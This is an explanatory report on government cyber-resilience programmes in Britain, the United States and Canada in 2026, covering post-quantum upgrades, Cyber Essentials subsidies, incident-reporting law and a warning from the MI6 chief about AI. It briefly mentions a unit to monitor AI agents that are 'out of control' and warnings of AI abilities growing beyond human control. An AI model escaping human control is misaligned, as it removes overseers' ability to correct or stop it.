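Suppose a manufacturer can replace its remote-access equipment now, or save £200,000 by waiting three years until it wears out. Suppose also that it would lose £5 million if someone read its traffic from those three years. Replacing the equipment now is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 4 percentage points. A defence supplier with long-lived designs might reasonably expect a reduction that large. A chain of cafés could wait, because hardly anyone would spend a lot of money to decrypt its orders.

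Other steps cost little and make sense for almost any firm. It can install updates that add post-quantum encryption, ask suppliers when theirs will arrive, and require support for it in new equipment. It can also list the information that has to stay secret for many years and upgrade the systems that carry it first. Whitehouse said that people using reputable online services and devices with automatic updates would get the protection without doing anything, and that it already covered about 70% of British internet traffic. That figure probably overstates progress, because a few large services carry much of the traffic and the old equipment that is hardest to upgrade carries very little.

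A firm with a small security team should not let the switch to new encryption algorithms delay more urgent repairs. The hackers who used ARTEX got in with stolen passwords and excessive permissions and did not need to break any encryption. Even Valsorda, who wants the new algorithms installed everywhere as soon as possible, acknowledged that flaws letting attackers run their own code on a company's machines might still matter more.

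## Government programmes for national resilience

National resilience is a country's ability to keep essential services running during an attack and to restore them afterwards. It depends on the suppliers that companies share as well as on how carefully each company follows the agencies' advice. When a large online service upgrades its encryption, millions of customers are better protected without doing anything, but an attack on a shared supplier can stop all its customers at once. Britain, the United States and Canada have all started programmes that go beyond such advice.

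### Why advice to single firms is not enough

Suppose 100 water companies each have a 1% chance of a serious outage in any year. If the outages are independent, about one company a year will have one, and its neighbours can lend it engineers and tankers. If all 100 instead depend on one cloud provider that has a 1% chance of failing each year, the average is still one outage a year, but all 100 happen together about once a century, when none of the companies can help the others.

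The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warned in October 2026 that an incident at a cloud provider, a supplier or an identity system (which checks who is logging in) can spread well beyond the organisation first compromised. Storm-0940's attack on ConnectWise spread this way.

Companies also have too little financial reason to prevent harm to others. In an invented example, a security measure costs a company £100,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of an outage by 2 percentage points. An outage would cost the company £3 million and its customers and neighbours another £7 million. The measure would save the company an average of £60,000 a year, which is less than it costs, so the company sensibly declines. The country loses out, because the average saving to everyone together would be £200,000 a year. More advice will not help, because the company has already calculated its own costs and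 savings correctly. A government could pay the missing £40,000 a year, require the measure by law, or make the company liable for the £7 million.

Small firms often lack expertise. A measure may be well worth the money, but a firm with 30 employees may have nobody who knows how to carry it out.

The 2025 cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover shows how costs can spread beyond the company attacked. The carmaker stopped production for about five weeks and put its direct costs at about £196 million. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body set up by the insurance industry to grade cyber incidents, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The larger figure includes the carmaker's own lost output, so the difference is not all harm to others. The government also guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to protect the suppliers, so taxpayers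 took on some of the risk. It is not established whether AI was used in the attack.

### Britain: cheaper certificates and a pledge

Cyber Essentials is the minimum standard that the British government recommends for organisations of all sizes. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials* sets out five technical controls, which cover firewalls, secure settings, updates, access to accounts and protection against malware. A company answers questions about its own systems for the basic certificate, and an assessor also tests them for the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus.

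In November 2026 the UK government cut the price of a first Cyber Essentials certificate by 75% for small and medium-sized firms. They now pay between £80 and £125 plus tax, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's press release *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). Chapman's *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (2026) puts the fund for the discount at £2.4 million.

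These figures imply a full price of £320 to £500 and a subsidy of £240 to £375 per firm, so the fund can pay for about 6,400 to 10,000 certificates. The scheme awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, of which 46,245 were basic and 15,185 were at the higher level (DCMS, 2026). That was 20% more than a year earlier (Muncaster, 2026). Even if none of the subsidised firms would have got certified otherwise, the fund would add no more than about the same number of certificates as that year's increase. Britain has roughly 1.4 million businesses with employees, so at most about 4% of them hold a certificate.

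The fee is probably not why most firms stay away. The government estimates that a significant attack costs an organisation £195,000 on average, so a £125 certificate pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of such an attack by about 0.06 percentage points. If the firm also spends £3,000 on staff time and new equipment, the certificate has to lower that chance by about 1.6 points. The discount does not cover those expenses, and the firm pays the full price when it renews after a year.

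The government most often cites insurance data as evidence that the scheme works, because certified organisations make 92% fewer claims. Some of that difference must be due to which firms volunteer for certification, since they were probably more careful to begin with. The controls also omit some measures that matter against automated attacks, such as offline backups and having someone available to respond at night.

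The Cyber Resilience Pledge, which ministers launched in July, uses large companies to reach small ones. Signatories promise to make cyber security a board responsibility, join the NCSC's free Early Warning service and require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. Signing is voluntary, but suppliers that want to keep their contracts have much less choice about meeting the requirement. Signatories can refer smaller suppliers for free certification, and some of those suppliers will also get a free adviser. A separate grant of up to £7 million pays for this, according to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026). The grant is likely to do more good than the discount, because an adviser supplies the expertise that small firms lack.

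The number of signatories rose from more than 140 in September to over 230 in November. But Martin's *UK launches long-delayed National Cyber Action Plan* reports that fewer than 15 companies in the FTSE 350, an index of Britain's largest listed firms, signed at the launch, even though ministers had written personally to each one. The early response was therefore weakest among the companies that could influence the most suppliers.

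### Britain: central defences and a new law

The government is also building defences that do not depend on each firm's decision. It announced most of the money in the October budget.

| Programme | Money | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Keep a national picture of weaknesses in infrastructure and the wider economy |
| Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents for national cyber defence |
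| National Agentic Security Unit | £40 million | Monitor and respond to AI agents that are out of control |
| Public-sector defences | £24 million | Protect public services with advanced AI |

The total is £194 million, about a tenth of the estimated cost of the Jaguar Land Rover attack. The Cyber Shield's share includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies.

The vulnerability centre, which will be part of the NCSC, has the clearest purpose. An up-to-date national record of exposed systems would have made the NCSC's overnight search in October for vulnerable refrigerators much faster. The record would also be very useful to a foreign intelligence service choosing targets, so the centre will have to protect it unusually well. Neither the centre nor the Cyber Shield has had time to produce results.

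Britain already regulates operators in sectors such as energy and water. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would extend regulation to data centres and some managed service providers, the companies that run other firms' IT. Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident to their regulators and the NCSC within 24 hours of learning of it, and send both a fuller report within 72 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) explains that the duty would also cover significant breaches that have not yet disrupted a service.

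A report filed within 24 hours comes too late to stop an intrusion that takes three hours, but it can help the NCSC warn the attackers' next targets. The rules for warning customers are weaker. Data centres, managed service providers and digital services would have to identify the customers an incident had probably harmed and keep them informed, but only after submitting the full report. A provider that did the minimum could wait three days to tell its customers, while intruders used its access to their systems.

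Customers may also mistake a real warning for a fraud, since both can ask them to change a password. Exclaimer, which sells email tools, found that 46% of 1,000 British adults had questioned whether a message was genuine. Providers could reduce this problem by agreeing with customers in advance on a way to check warnings.

In October the government added an amendment on AI. It is meant to help officials understand how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Detailed rules and a consultation with industry will follow. If the rules require victims to report what they know about attackers' use of AI, Britain could start to fill the evidence gap that has made the agencies' forecasts so hard to check, although many victims will not know whether their attackers used it.

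The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take it up again on 7 December. Martin still called it a bill on 9 December.

### The United States: sharing information through a weakened agency

On 14 July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse meant to improve cyber security for critical infrastructure, according to the American Hospital Association. A clearinghouse collects information from many organisations and passes it on to others that can use it. For example, if a power company finds an intruder using a supplier's account, a hospital with the same supplier can check its own records the same day.

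The burden of sharing falls on the power company. Its staff have to write the report during an emergency, and its lawyers may worry that a customer will use it in court. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits over sharing technical information about threats if they follow its rules, which include removing personal details unrelated to the threat. It also lets competitors exchange such information without breaking competition law. Sharing is voluntary under the Act, and companies can still be sued over the breach itself.

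The protection has been unreliable because the law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it in November only until the end of January 2026. A cautious lawyer will hesitate to base a company's procedures on a law that may expire in a few months, which is the best argument for the ten-year extension Shri Thanedar wanted.

Sharing also needs people to sort the reports and call the companies at risk. CISA, which would normally do much of this work, lost a third of its staff between January 2025 and June 2026. For the 2026 financial year, the White House proposed to cut the agency's budget by nearly $500 million, about a sixth, and argued that this would return it to its core mission. A smaller agency could still run a good clearinghouse if most of the sorting is automatic, but operators dealing with an emergency, such as a flooded pumping station, need to be able to talk to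 a person.

Gold Eagle's success should be measured by how quickly a warning from one operator reaches others and how many of them act on it. The number of reports it receives would be a poor measure, since reports don't protect anyone unless they are read.

Congress also passed a law in 2022 directing CISA to write rules that require infrastructure operators to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

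### Canada: running services without trusted systems

The British and American programmes mostly try to prevent intrusions or spread warnings of them. Canada's Critical Infrastructure Resilience and Escalated Threat Navigation initiative (CIREN) is based on the assumption that prevention will sometimes fail. The Canadian centre wants operators to prepare for periods when important systems, suppliers or communications are unavailable or "cannot be trusted".

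An untrusted system can be harder to deal with than one that has stopped, because its screens may look normal and somebody has to decide whether they are accurate.

A water company could prepare by reviewing what each pumping station needs from outside. It would check whether engineers could still open the control software if it had to cut off its cloud login service, and how the control room would reach them if the phone network also failed. It might also find that it orders chlorine through a supplier's website and has only nine days' stock. The remedies are fairly simple, such as local accounts, radios, printed settings and a larger chemical store, but the company has to buy and maintain them even in years without an incident.

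Operators bear these costs unless the government pays, and they have the incentive problem described above. The centre presents CIREN as help for owners and operators rather than as a legal requirement. In June 2025, the Canadian government introduced a separate bill, C-8, to impose legal security duties on operators in telecommunications, energy, finance and transport.

The July attacks on American water utilities provide some indirect evidence for the Canadian approach, because the ability to switch to manual operation helped to limit the damage. An exercise also shows clearly whether staff can keep the water flowing without their usual systems, whereas a company may never learn whether its certificate prevented an attack.

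US hospitals have received similar advice. John Riggi, the AHA's national adviser for cybersecurity and risk, responded to the Five Eyes warning in June by telling them to plan for long periods of clinical work without their normal systems.

### Advice, subsidy or legal duty

British ministers still rely mainly on persuasion. In the National Cyber Action Plan, launched on 9 December 2026, the government asked all businesses to join Early Warning and rehearse their recovery, and larger ones to also buy cyber insurance and keep an incident-response firm on contract. The only new legal obligation in the version that Martin saw was a ban on ransom payments by the public sector and some infrastructure operators. The government added that it "will not hesitate to intervene further", but did not say how it would decide whether to intervene.

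Advice can be changed more quickly than law. The NCSC can revise its guidance in a week, whereas the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill has been in development for more than five years. Detailed rules also encourage companies to do only what an inspector will check. But the government admitted in the plan that "too many organisations fail to act until they suffer a cyber incident", and the FTSE 350's response to the pledge suggests that personal letters from ministers do little to change this.

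In their August letter, firms asked for public money for essential services that cannot afford their own defence. A subsidy makes sense where the public gets most of the benefit and the operator has no money to spend, but it is wasteful where a firm would have done the work anyway.

In November, a House of Lords committee on national resilience called the government complacent and said the bill's scope "is limited" (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). The committee accepted that the bill would set a useful baseline, but wanted it to cover more organisations and wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce it. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, told the committee that the government's plans were not adequate to the threat. The Cabinet Office replied that it would review the report and was already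 working with local, regional and national bodies to improve resilience.

The Lords had also defeated the government twice in October, voting for regular reviews of the law and for a register of foreign powers that threaten British cyber security. SC Media UK's *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill* describes a further proposal, to make executives personally liable. This would get their attention, but it could give them a reason to keep quiet about an incident.

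The bill leaves out most of the public sector, which weakens the government's case. A senior official in the Government Cyber Unit told the committee that the sector had "extremely low levels of resilience". A few weeks later, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and pensions, left some services offline for at least a week. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attack was "AI-enabled".

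Legal duties seem best suited to shared suppliers, such as large data centres and IT providers, because their failures do the most harm to others and they can afford compliance teams. At a firm with 30 employees, which needs advice more than penalties, the same duties would mostly produce paperwork. Britain's bill and supplier grants roughly follow this division. Software makers are the main omission, since a flaw in their products can expose thousands of customers. The government has promised only to consult on extending security rules for software and on whether liability for incidents "should sit differently across the economy".

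### What the head of MI6 asked of AI developers

Developers of AI models are another group whose decisions can harm people who never dealt with them. Blaise Metreweli, the chief of Britain's foreign intelligence agency, MI6, spoke at the Doha Forum in Qatar on 5 December 2026. She urged developers to open their laboratories and technologies to testing and to keep humans involved in all key decisions, according to the Associated Press story carried by AsiaOne, *British spy chief warns of AI's 'catastrophic risks' and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

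Metreweli told the audience to expect "a period of broad, complex cyber disruption". She said MI6 was tracking potentially catastrophic risks, including rogue actors using AI to attack critical infrastructure, develop chemical or biological weapons, or undermine the cryptography the world economy depends on. She called recursive self-improvement "imminent", meaning that AI systems would help to build more capable successors. She wanted mechanisms to keep AI's abilities from growing beyond human control.

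Metreweli relied mostly on MI6's position as evidence. She said the agency was "with the labs" and had a privileged view of the technology, but AsiaOne reported no probabilities or particular cases. In the official transcript, *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026* (Metreweli, 2026), she also warned of "unprecedented danger" from increasingly autonomous tools at a time of international tension. The words "may" and "potentially" leave open how large these risks are.

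The request for testing is the more practical of the two. AISI's tests have given defenders some of the best public evidence on what new models can do. But testing alone does not stop a release, and Moonshot went ahead with releasing Kimi K3. Metreweli acknowledged that a model released anywhere could pose a risk everywhere. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a global agreement.

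It is less clear what she meant by key decisions. The phrase could cover a company's decision to release a model or an agent's decision to shut down a server. If it covers the second, it fits poorly with the Cyber Shield, because the NCSC expects the Shield's agents to work without human intervention in some cases.

Metreweli argued that developers should act voluntarily, without waiting for a law, because regulation will lag behind the technology. Three weeks earlier, the Lords committee had also considered the slow pace of legislation, but concluded that Parliament should require more. In remarks prepared for the launch of the action plan, Dan Jarvis, the security minister, argued that "greater guardrails on AI alone" would not fix Britain's old vulnerabilities, and that government and industry had to raise their own standards.
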